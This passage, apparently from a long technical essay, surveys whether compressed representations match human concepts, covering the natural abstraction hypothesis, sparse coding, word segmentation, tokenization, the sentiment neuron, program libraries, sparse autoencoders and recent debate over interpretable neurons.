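This result is not purely unsupervised, because the learner needs the class labels. The labels don't have to name the concepts, but someone has already sorted the animals into kinds, so human categories can enter through the labels, as they can through Y in the information bottleneck.

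Zheng and colleagues recovered the known concepts in artificial data more accurately when the data met their conditions. On small pictures of clothes, varying their units changed a pullover's sleeve length, torso length and shoulder width. Those names, like "stroke" for the MNIST latents, are the researchers' own descriptions.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The world may supply the diversity that Zheng and colleagues get from labelled classes. This idea underlies AI safety researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, probably the strongest argument for expecting learned units to resemble human concepts. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique, describes the hypothesis as the view that the world has fairly compact summaries useful for prediction, and that many kinds of cognitive system converge on them.

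Wentworth divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three claims. The first is that only a small part of the information in a system matters to things far away from it. A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but it affects the rest of a gearbox almost entirely through its angle of rotation, and noise obscures most of the other details. The second is that compact summaries of the information that matters far away are the concepts people use. The third is that a wide variety of learners arrive at the same summaries.

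*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives some everyday evidence for this. It points out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. It also mentions that neural networks contain much that people can interpret, and that different networks, including vision models, seem to develop similar representations.

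The impossibility theorem shows that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that learners will converge, because two learners could predict the ball pictures equally well with different units. Real learners may still converge, since they may share the same biases and real data may be more varied than the ball pictures. Experiments are needed to test whether they do, and to test the claims about the world and about people, which the theorem doesn't address.

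#### When one learner can translate another's concepts

Wentworth and Lorell replace the broad hypothesis with a precise question. Suppose two learners make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. When can one learner be sure that its variable Λ is a function of the other's, whatever the other has chosen? They require that each learner's variable fully accounts for the connection between the two parts:

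P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

They call this condition mediation. They then prove that the guarantee holds exactly when Λ also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. "Latent" has a broader meaning here than it does for SAEs, where it refers to an entry in the code. The unknown bias of a die is an example. If 1,000 rolls are split into two halves, one half gives no further information about the other once the bias is known, and either half is enough to estimate the bias fairly well. Temperature plays the same role for two separate regions of a gas at equilibrium.

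The other learner's variable also satisfies mediation, so everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through it. Either part alone determines Λ, so Λ is part of what they have in common, and the other learner's variable must determine it. Conversely, the other learner could use X₁ or X₂ itself as its hidden variable. For Λ to be a function of the other learner's variable in both cases, each part alone must determine Λ.

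Exact natural latents are rare, but the result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who sees 1,000 flips can nearly always tell whether heads or tails came up more often in the previous 1,000, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias could also tell, with an average remaining uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

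However, natural latents do not fully solve the rotation problem. Two natural latents for the same parts of the world must carry the same information, but may encode it differently. For example, if two regions of a gas share a temperature and a pressure, and that pair of numbers is a natural latent, then any invertible mixture of the two is also a natural latent. To separate temperature from pressure, a learner needs other cases, such as two tanks in thermal contact that share a temperature but have different pressures.

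#### Objections to the hypothesis

Wentworth and Lorell assume that both learners divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, but critics doubt that there is always one right division. Suppose two particles are always close together, both on the left of a wall or both on the right. Their positions share information, because either one is enough to tell which side both particles are on. But a physicist could equally well describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, and then neither number gives any information about the other. Apart from scale, this change of description is again a rotation by 45 degrees. Wentworth answers that physical things interact locally, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide the world. Critics have replied that midpoints and distances are reasonable descriptions too.

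A guarantee about information may also be of little practical use, because one learner's variable can be a function of another's even if nobody could compute that function, as with a well-encrypted message and its contents. Interpretability researchers need a translation they can carry out.

Other critiques, including *Abstractions are not Natural*, argue that abstractions depend on the observer. Rate-distortion theory partly supports this view, because learners with different goals will use different measures of distortion. People also differ in the abstractions they use. Traditional Polynesian navigators, for example, imagined a reference island and tracked its position against the stars, a method that Western anthropologists found very hard to understand. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the world has a limited number of good abstractions, and that people choose among them according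 to their tools and needs. This weaker claim would not guarantee that a given network uses the same abstractions as we do.

Few experiments have tested the hypothesis directly, and Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on this research full time. In an early simulation, Wentworth built a random network of linked variables and compared two distant regions with 110 variables each. The information connecting the regions had only about 3 to 10 dimensions, which supports the claim that a small summary can capture how distant parts of such a system are related. But people have no concepts for the parts of a random network, so the simulation could not test whether people use such summaries as concepts.

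## Units found by compressing images, text and programs

People have words for what they see in pictures and hear in speech, but not for the parts of a random network. Since the 1990s, researchers have compressed images, text and programs and compared the resulting units with brain cells, printed words, reaction times and people's descriptions. Some of these comparisons are much more informative about human concepts than others.

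### Edges in photographs

In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained a program on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenery. The program rebuilds each patch I as a weighted sum of small patterns φᵢ, and it learns the patterns that minimise

‖I − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ).

Here aᵢ is the weight of pattern i in the patch, σ sets the scale of the weights, and λ has the same role as in an SAE. S can be |x|, as in an SAE's penalty, or a similar curve such as log(1 + x²). Unlike an SAE, the program has no encoder, so it has to search for the best weights for each patch.

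After the program had processed about 400,000 patches, most of the 192 patterns looked like short edges or stripes, each with its own position, angle and width. The average entropy of a weight was 4.0 bits, compared with 4.6 bits for the random patterns the program started with. If the sender encodes each weight separately, that saves about 115 bits per patch.

The result depended on sparsity. Principal component analysis, which finds uncorrelated patterns that capture as much variance as possible, produced patterns that covered the whole patch. It produced nearly the same patterns from images with the same mix of coarse and fine detail but no real edges.

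Olshausen and Field compared their patterns with simple cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle in a small part of the visual field. The range of detail each pattern covered averaged 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for simple cells. The patterns were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for simple cells. Olshausen and Field call these values reasonably similar.

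These units match the brain, but they don't yet match a human concept. One of them might be active on every patch with a steep edge left of centre, whether the edge belongs to a tree trunk, a rock or a shadow. A person can describe such a unit, so it is interpretable, but people don't normally group things that way. The nearest everyday category, "edge", covers all positions and angles, so its instances are spread over most of the 192 units.

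The program also recovered known causes when they were sparse. Olshausen and Field made artificial images by adding up a few pixels, stripes or edge-like patterns at a time, and the program found the patterns they had used.

### Words in unbroken speech

Speakers rarely pause between words, so an infant who hears "thedogsawthecat" has to work out where each word begins and ends. One way to do this is to use a two-part code, with a lexicon that spells each word once and a text that refers to the words by number.

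Suppose an unspaced text of 400 words uses only "the", "dog", "cat" and "saw". The sender spells out the lexicon using 27 symbols (26 letters and an end-of-entry marker). Each symbol takes log₂ 27, or about 4.75, bits. Each entry takes four symbols, so the lexicon takes about 76 bits. Each word in the text takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the text takes 800 bits and the total is about 876. Spelling out all 1,200 letters of the text would take about 5,700 bits.

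Now suppose the sender adds "thedog" as a fifth entry and keeps "the" and "dog", which also occur apart. Spelling the new entry takes 33 bits. The code for every word also grows from 2 bits to log₂ 5, or 2.32, which adds 129 bits over 400 words. Each "the dog" then takes one code instead of two, which saves 2.32 bits, so the new entry shortens the message overall once the pair occurs about 70 times (162/2.32).

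If the four words were equally common and came in random order, "the dog" would occur only about 25 times, and the shorter code would keep the two words separate. But in a text that repeats "the dog" very often, the shorter code has an entry for the whole phrase. How often the phrase must occur depends on the code. If common entries get shorter codes, and "the" and "dog" each occur 100 times, about 56 occurrences of the phrase are enough.

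Brent and Cartwright (1996), in *Distributional regularity and phonotactic constraints are useful for segmentation*, proposed that children learn words in roughly this way. They give the example of three utterances, "doyouseethekitty", "seethekitty" and "doyoulikethekitty". The correct division takes 39 characters, counting each letter and index number in the word list and each index number in the encoded utterances. Treating "thekitty" as one word takes 35, because "the" and "kitty" never occur apart. Treating "yousee" as one word takes 45, because "you" and "see" also need their own entries in the word list.

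They then ran a program on phonetic transcripts of nine mothers talking to their children, with about 170 utterances per mother. A word counted as correct only if both its ends matched those of a word in the printed transcript. On average, 41.3% of the program's words were correct, and it found 47.3% of the printed words. Placing the right number of boundaries at random gave 13.4% on both measures.

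The scores rose to 75.7% and 68.3% when Brent and Cartwright required every word to contain a vowel and to begin and end with consonants that English allows there. Much of the final match therefore came from knowledge about sounds rather than description length. The program could learn some of that knowledge, since it did just as well when it took the permitted consonants from the beginnings and ends of utterances.

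#### When a shorter code gives worse words

*A Bayesian framework for word segmentation* (Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson, 2009) uses probabilities instead of bits. Minimising description length is the special case of this approach where the prior probability of a lexicon falls exponentially with its length. The paper compares two models on 9,790 utterances spoken to young children. The unigram model treats words as independent, and the bigram model lets each word depend on the one before it.

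They scored the results with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the program's words that are correct) and recall R (the share of the correct words that the program found):

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

For example, if "look at the big dog there" comes out as "look at the bigdo g the re", three of the program's seven words are correct and it has found three of the six real words, so F1 is 0.46. They also scored Brent's 1999 program, which treats words as independent too.

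| Model | F1, words in the text | F1, boundaries | F1, lexicon entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brent's 1999 program | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Unigram model | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Bigram model | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.59 |

About 30% of the unigram model's lexicon consisted of phrases such as "what's that" and "do you". "That" makes up 2.4% of all the words in the transcripts but 46% of the words after "what's". A model that treats words as independent can capture this regularity only by storing "what's that" as a single word. The correct division of the transcripts took 11% more bits to encode than the model's own division.

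Brent's program scored higher on words only because its search did not find the shortest code. Goldwater and colleagues calculated that, under Brent's own model, their division of the transcripts, which treated many phrases as single units, had a code about an eighth shorter than the one Brent's program found. A better search would have compressed the transcripts further but found fewer of the words.

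When Goldwater and colleagues shuffled all the words in the transcripts, making the words nearly independent, the unigram model's F1 rose to 0.96. They also tested the model on the original word order, giving it the complete list of correct words and making any other entry extremely improbable, but phrases still made up 13% of its lexicon.

The bigram model can record that "that" often follows "what's" without merging them, and it found many more of the words. Yet the two models' codes differed in length by less than 1%. The units each model found depended heavily on what other regularities its code could express. Hu and Guo (2025) reimplemented both models in *Using Context to Improve Word Segmentation* and also found that the bigram model did better.

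Printed spaces may not be the right standard for judging these units. The bigram model lost points for treating suffixes such as "-ing" as separate words, although suffixes have meanings. Brent and Cartwright point out that nobody knows exactly which units people memorise, and that these may include idioms such as "kick the bucket". The unigram model treated "thank you" and "bye bye" as single units, as young children also seem to do, but it stored many more phrases than researchers have observed in children.

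### Tokens and the parts of words

Language models need a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which developers often build with a compression method called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The method ignores morphemes, the meaningful parts of words. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o has a single token for "interdisciplinary" but splits "intradisciplinary" into "intr", "ad" and "isciplinary", which cuts through the prefix "intra".

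*Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient* (Haslett, Chan and Hsiao, 2025) examined whether people process words in pieces similar to language models' tokens. It used data from an earlier experiment in which people decided as fast as they could whether a string of letters was a word. People usually decide faster after a related word, an effect called priming. French speakers recognised "morphine" in 628 milliseconds after "aspirine" (aspirin) and in 690 after "conclusion". "Morphine" and "aspirine" are related in meaning, but they also share the token "ine".

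Haslett and colleagues found that, across 17 languages, priming between words with the same ending was stronger when that ending was a token, even after they controlled for its length. This held for the tokens of all four language models they tried. They also studied English word associations, in which people more often answer with a similar-sounding word when the word they are given has few close relatives in meaning. Shared tokens helped to predict this tendency, but other shared strings of letters did not improve the prediction.

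The priming analysis did not separate tokens from morphemes, so some of the effect may come from endings that are also suffixes. The association analysis avoided this problem by using only words with a single morpheme. Together, the two analyses are fairly good evidence that some tokens match pieces of words that people use in reading and recall.

However, these are units of spelling or sound, not of meaning, and they can distort a model's judgments of meaning. Haslett and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of how closely two words were related with an independent measure based on the contexts in which words appear. The correlation was 0.22 for pairs without a shared token and 0.05 for pairs with one. GPT-4o tended to rate unrelated words as similar if they shared a token.

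### A unit for sentiment

By the early 2000s, topic models had found themes such as art and education in unlabelled text, but they worked from whole words. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) instead trained the network with the sentiment neuron to predict text one byte at a time. They trained it for a month on 82 million Amazon reviews. The network had 4,096 units and reached 1.12 bits per byte, compared with 8 for uncompressed text.

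They then trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the activity of these units, with a penalty that pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero. One unit stood out, and it had formed without labels, although labels were needed to find it. A single threshold on this unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

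This is a match in the strict sense, because people had labelled the reviews as positive or negative beforehand. Radford and colleagues also showed that the network used the unit. When they fixed its value at 1, the network generated positive reviews, and at −1 it generated mostly negative ones.

The network plausibly tracks sentiment because doing so improves compression. An average review in the training data has about 460 bytes, which take about 520 bits at 1.12 bits per byte. If knowing that a customer is unhappy doubles the probability of "disappointing", it saves one bit whenever that word occurs. These savings add up because sentiment affects many words in a review.

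That does not explain why a single unit carried nearly all the information. A network that spread sentiment over 50 units could predict the text equally well, much as rotated units can also describe the ball pictures. Radford and colleagues suggest that their network's design may have helped, because its gates act on each unit separately, but they leave the question open.

The unit also depended on the training data. Radford and colleagues think a network trained on novels would be unlikely to preserve the exact sentiment of a product review. Their own network, trained on product reviews, did poorly at judging how similar image captions were in meaning. Researchers have since largely turned from single neurons to SAE latents.

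### Routines in a library of programs

Programs can be compressed with a library of routines, just as text can be compressed with a lexicon of words. In *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020), the system of that name writes short programs to solve tasks. Each task consists of a few examples, such as some unsorted lists of numbers and the sorted versions. Once it has solved some tasks, DreamCoder rewrites its programs to expose what they have in common and adds routines to its library as long as they reduce

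L(library) + Σ L(rewritten program),

where the sum covers all the solved tasks. It then uses the larger library to attempt harder tasks, with a neural network to guide the search.

On 109 tasks involving lists of numbers, DreamCoder built a library of about 20 routines. One finds the nth largest number in a list, using an earlier routine that finds the maximum. With this library, a program for sorting a list needs 5 function calls. The same program written with the original operations needs 32, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10⁷² years. Starting from more basic operations, DreamCoder also rediscovered "map", a standard routine that applies a function to every item in a list.

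The researchers chose the name "nth largest", but it is easy to check because it has an exact definition and anyone can run the routine on new lists. However, human concepts also entered through the tasks, because people had chosen sorting as a problem worth solving. A library that shortens the solutions to such problems is likely to contain routines that programmers recognise.

Wong, McCarthy and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying concept libraries from language about object structure*, compared libraries with the words people use. They generated 2,000 objects of eight kinds, including line drawings of vehicles and furniture, and block models of houses and bridges. They asked 465 people to write step-by-step instructions for drawing or building some of them.

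For each kind of object, they compared four libraries. The smallest had only basic elements such as lines or blocks. The others added progressively larger parts, up to routines for almost an entire object. They defined the cost of a library as

C = |L| + (1/N) Σ |π|,

where |L| is the number of entries, |π| is the length of the program for one object and N is the number of objects. The smallest library needed long programs, while the largest had short programs but many entries. The cost was generally lowest for one of the two libraries in between.

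Wong and colleagues used a statistical translation model to learn which words went with which routines, and measured how well each library predicted the words for new objects. For most of the eight kinds of object, the library that compressed the objects most also predicted the words best. People tended to name parts such as windows and wheels, which are larger than a line but can be reused in many objects.

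This is some of the most direct evidence that a short code uses the parts people name, but the researchers built all four libraries by hand from the routines that had generated the objects, so no compressor discovered those parts. Their scoring formula also differs from an ordinary two-part code because it averages the program lengths instead of adding them. With 250 objects of each kind, adding them would give the programs much more weight and might favour a larger library.

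People's words also depended on what else was in the picture. They could call the same circle a knob on furniture and a wheel on a vehicle, so one entry in a library can correspond to more than one human category.

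## Sparse autoencoders applied to neural network activations

Few neurons in later language models looked as easy to name as the sentiment neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron is the most natural unit of a network's computation, but not of human understanding. Anthropic trained an SAE on the activations of a one-layer language model, and in 2024 extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Researchers found the latents easier to interpret than neurons. More recent work has shown that the training objective causes some latents to miss examples of the concepts they represent. In 2026, several researchers argued that neurons had been fairly easy to interpret all along.

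### More features than dimensions

Researchers usually train SAEs because of the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network tracks more features (properties of its input) than its activation vector has dimensions. Suppose a network has only two numbers to record whether a text is in French, is a poem, and is about cooking. It can give the three properties directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read off a property, the next layer takes the dot product of the vector with that property's direction and replaces negative results with 0. A French news report gives the vector (1, 0), which reads as 1 for French and 0 for the other two.

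This works only when the properties rarely occur together. A French poem gives (0.5, 0.87), which reads as 0.5 for each of its two properties instead of 1. A French poem about cooking gives (0, 0), so all three of its properties read as 0.

Each property has its own direction, but the first number in the vector changes with all three, so that number is polysemantic. Larger vectors can hold far more directions with much less interference. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, so reading one property picks up about 2% of the strength of another. An SAE is meant to find the properties' directions.

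### ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs

The original type computes its code and reconstruction as

z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d z + b_d,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, the W's are matrices of learned weights, and the b's are learned constants. Each column of W_d is one latent's direction. Training uses the L1 penalty, λ‖z‖₁.

This penalty has the unwanted effect of shrinking latent values and dropping weak features. If a single latent represents a feature of strength a, the value that minimises (a − z)² + λz is z = a − λ/2. With λ = 2, a feature of strength 5 gets a value of 4, and any feature weaker than 1 gets no active latent. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) also note in *Aligned Training* that halving every value in the code and doubling the length of every direction gives the same reconstruction for half the penalty, so researchers have to fix the lengths or include them in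 the penalty.

A TopK SAE avoids the shrinkage because it limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing their size. But it allows the same number for every input, however complicated.

Matryoshka SAEs are trained to reconstruct the input from each of several nested sets of latents. In one version, the sets are the first 96 latents, the first 288, and so on up to the whole dictionary. In another, the nesting applies to sparsity, so the sets are the 64 most active latents, the 128 most active, and so on. Both designs encourage an SAE to represent broad features first and add details afterwards.

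### How sparsity leaves gaps in a concept

Suppose a vision network represents tennis by a direction t and a tennis racket by a perpendicular direction r, both of length 1. A photograph of tennis without a visible racket gives the vector t, and one with a visible racket gives t + r. An SAE with latents for t and r can reconstruct both vectors exactly, using one active latent for the first and two for the second.

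Another SAE could have latents for t and (t + r)/√2. It reconstructs a racket photograph, whose activation is t + r, from the second latent alone, with a value of √2. The first latent must be zero on that photograph. The encoder can compute it by taking the dot product of its input with t − r, which gives 1 for t and 1 − 1 = 0 for t + r.

If 60 of 100 tennis photographs show a racket, the first SAE uses an average of 1.6 active latents per photograph and the second uses 1. The L1 penalty is also lower for the second SAE, because the total activity on a racket photograph falls from 2 to 1.41. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so no term in the objective is worse for the second SAE.

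This is called feature absorption, and it leaves the "tennis" latent active on only 40 of the 100 tennis photographs. A person who looked through the latent's strongest examples would label it "tennis", and the label would fit every one of them. But as a match for the human category, the latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, for an F1 of 0.57. Absorption could also explain why a latent for words beginning with "b" misses some of those words, but not why it is active on "getBean".

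A Matryoshka SAE's training objective discourages absorption. If the tennis latent must reconstruct a racket photograph without the racket latent, the squared error is 1 when the tennis latent is active (r is missing) and 2 when it is inactive (t + r is missing).

Feature splitting has a similar cause. A larger dictionary has room for separate latents for, for example, tennis on grass, tennis on clay and indoor tennis. Each describes its photographs more exactly than a general tennis latent, and still only one is active at a time. The general latent may then disappear. In absorption, the general latent remains and still looks general, so the problem is harder to notice. Counting bits instead of active latents can limit some splitting, as the examples of furry animals and birds showed.

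*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves with a two-dimensional example that reconstruction error and the number of active latents don't determine which concepts an SAE preserves. Suppose two inputs have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs the first as (1.5, 0) and the second exactly, while another reconstructs the first exactly and the second as (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and use one latent per input, but they distort different properties.

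Deshpande then trained SAEs on GPT-2 with an extra training term that rewarded preserving whatever a linear classifier could read from the activations. These SAEs lost 10.6–11.4% less of this information than ordinary SAEs with similar error and sparsity. But in one comparison on Pythia, another language model, the extra term did not make known concepts easier to find in a few latents.

### Do latents form hierarchies?

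People arrange many of their concepts in hierarchies, such as tennis rackets under tennis and roosters under birds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven requirements for similar hierarchies of latents. The latents should be interpretable, children should be more specific than their parent, and the children of one parent should resemble one another.

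The other four requirements concern activity. Whenever the child c is active, the parent p should be active too, which they measure as

P(p is active | c is active).

The parent should usually be at least as active as the child. An active parent should often have at least one active child, since most pictures of tennis show a particular aspect of it. Across inputs where a parent has an active child, the parent's activity should rise with that of its most active child.

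They trained six types of SAE, most with 6,144 latents, on activations from three models that process images. To find hierarchies, they linked two latents as parent and child if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's activity. They then removed small fragments and latents with too many children. The table gives the results for CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions.

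| Type of SAE | Latents in the hierarchy | Parents | Latents at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Groups with different penalties | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit (picks latents one by one) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Built-in two-level hierarchy | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |

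The ordinary TopK SAE did fairly well on meaning, although it wasn't trained to learn a hierarchy. Its child latents were generally more specific than their parents and resembled one another. But its parents seldom had an active child, and the activation strengths of parent and child were inconsistent. The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity had the most consistent activity overall and the only deep hierarchy. The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries learned mostly broad latents with no clear order.

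Building the hierarchy into the SAE's design worked badly. The children were reliably active with their parents, but they were usually less specific and often had no recognisable theme. One parent covered kitchens and living rooms, and its children had no clear connection to either.

Grandien and colleagues found a second, "soft" form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. Suppose the racket latent's direction is 0.6t + 0.8r, so that it already contains some tennis. Three photographs show equally clear tennis, with a strength of 1, but the racket has strengths of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. The racket latent then has values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. It supplies 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 of the tennis, which leaves 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 for the tennis latent. Someone who used the tennis latent to measure how much tennis a picture contains would wrongly conclude that the picture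 with the clearest racket contained the least.

In every type of SAE, parent and child activity rose together on average, but each type had many parents that showed the opposite relationship. An L1 penalty rewards soft absorption because soft absorption lowers total activity, while a TopK rule at least does nothing to prevent it. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent activity might be more useful than a sparser one without it.

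These scores rely on the similarity of images inside the model, not on human judgement. The measure of specificity seems sound. In ImageNet, a photograph collection whose classes people have arranged in a hierarchy, it rated the child as more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs. Some of the learned groupings would still surprise people. One Matryoshka SAE placed angels among the birds, presumably because of their wings. It also grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under a single parent. These look different, but captions use the word "pool" for them, so human language had influenced the grouping through CLIP's training. About 1,700 latents in the same type of SAE overlapped so much with a sibling that they may be redundant.

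### What changes with the random seed

Brzozowski and Chung cite several studies in which SAEs trained on the same activations, differing only in their random seeds, often learned substantially different dictionaries. If SAE latents were a network's true features, the SAEs should have found the same ones. Researchers usually measure how well two dictionaries agree by finding, for each direction in one, the closest direction in the other, and averaging the cosines.

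Brzozowski and Chung attribute the differences between SAEs trained from different seeds to the objective, which has many solutions with the same loss, so the result depends on the random starting point. There are many solutions partly because each latent has both an encoder row, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. In standard SAEs, the dot product of the two is close to 1 for many latents but close to 0 for a substantial fraction. Latents with higher products were more likely to reappear in another SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and somewhat easier to explain (0.32). Forcing every product to equal 1 made dictionaries from different seeds more alike. It also nearly eliminated latents that are never active, which were about 20% of the latents in standard ReLU SAEs with small dictionaries.

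Disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds limits claims about recovery. If there is one true dictionary, two SAEs that disagree cannot both have recovered all of it. Some latents found by only one SAE may still be real, because a small dictionary has to leave out many features and different seeds may leave out different ones. A researcher with a single SAE cannot tell these real latents from artefacts.

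Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence of a match with human concepts than it seems. Absorption improves sparsity equally for every seed, so two SAEs could both learn a tennis latent that leaves out rackets. More stable SAEs make results easier to reproduce, but their latents can still have the same gaps in every run.

### Sparsity or good prediction?

An SAE adds a second round of compression to a network that has already learned to predict its data. To find out which round makes units readable, researchers can build sparsity into the network and compare it with an ordinary network that predicts equally well. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) did this in *Sparse Transformer* with five-layer language models trained on simple children's stories. In their main model, only the eight most active of each layer's 8,192 neurons can contribute to any token.

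For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description based on the examples that activated the neuron most strongly. It then used only the description to predict which of 20 new examples activated the neuron, when ten did and ten did not. The explanation score is the share of examples it classified correctly, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Explanation score | 95% interval |
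|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, eight neurons active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model and the 1,024-neuron dense model compress the stories about equally well, but their scores differ widely. Across the 35 models that Korznikov and colleagues trained, loss fell as the layers got wider and as more neurons could be active. The wide dense model therefore compresses better than the sparse one, but its neurons are much harder to describe. In these models, the readable units came mainly from sparsity, and good prediction alone did not produce them.

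Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight required layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. But the vocabulary of children's stories is simple, and the models were tiny by current standards. The neurons the researchers examined by hand responded to things such as verbs for planning, loud noises and the moral at the end of a story. These neurons are interpretable, but nobody had fixed the categories beforehand.

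The researchers also used the sparse model to test an SAE against known units. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to its layer's output, so the output is a sum of eight directions from a list of 8,192. They trained an SAE on this output with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. It captured about 96% of the variance, but the average cosine between a true direction and the closest SAE direction was only 0.465 (an angle of about 62 degrees). As in the tests on artificial activations, an SAE could reconstruct its input well without recovering the true directions.

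A transcoder did better, with an average cosine of 0.709. It has the same sparse design as an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it has to approximate the layer's computation and not just its result. The advantage held at other levels and types of sparsity.

Korznikov and colleagues then compressed the sparse layer in a different way, by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate its 8,192 neurons. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the original ones. One responded to a mixture of body parts after "own", verbs after "they", "again" or "in" after "together", and expressions of time after "upon". Original neurons that were often active together tended to share dense neurons. Compression can therefore make units easier to interpret when it limits how many are active at once, but mix several patterns into one unit when it limits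 the total number of units.

### The case for ordinary neurons

The argument for SAEs assumes that individual neurons in ordinary networks respond to mixtures of unrelated concepts. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) disputes this. Cammarata had helped find some of the original examples of polysemantic neurons, including one in the image network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now believes that this neuron detects a V shape that the two have in common.

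InceptionV1's last layer had seemed almost entirely uninterpretable. After Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the network's design, without changing its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the neurons in the smallest ones covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars, where a larger one had many neurons for particular kinds of car. This resembles feature splitting, but in the network itself, without an SAE. If superposition were the main cause of polysemanticity, neurons in the smallest networks should instead have combined unrelated concepts the most.

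For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each one a pole. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, another 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% were not yet understood. By contrast, in 2023 the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

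These percentages depend on what counts as one function, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for the Titanic is also weakly active on stories of other voyages and on steam engines. Another began by detecting "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, so the neuron can be interpreted, but its final set of inputs doesn't match any ordinary category.

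*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from Goodfire, tested descriptions of neurons more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Given a description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, because the description "sport" might separate passages about tennis from random text almost as well as "tennis" would. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activity token by token, and the simulation reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

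*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes "John" more likely as the next word, so it has the same effect on the output even though it looks polysemantic when judged by topic. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

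The explanation scores for Korznikov and colleagues' dense models seem to contradict these results, but the tests were very different. Their models were much smaller, and their descriptions came from a quick look at the strongest examples, whereas Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron. Both results may even arise because an ordinary network is already fairly sparse in practice, without a rule that forces it to be. In the Qwen model, neurons had most of their influence when their activity was in the top or bottom 3% of its range, and switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations for each token raised the loss by only 2.9%.

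Critics doubt that readable neurons would make networks easy to understand. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

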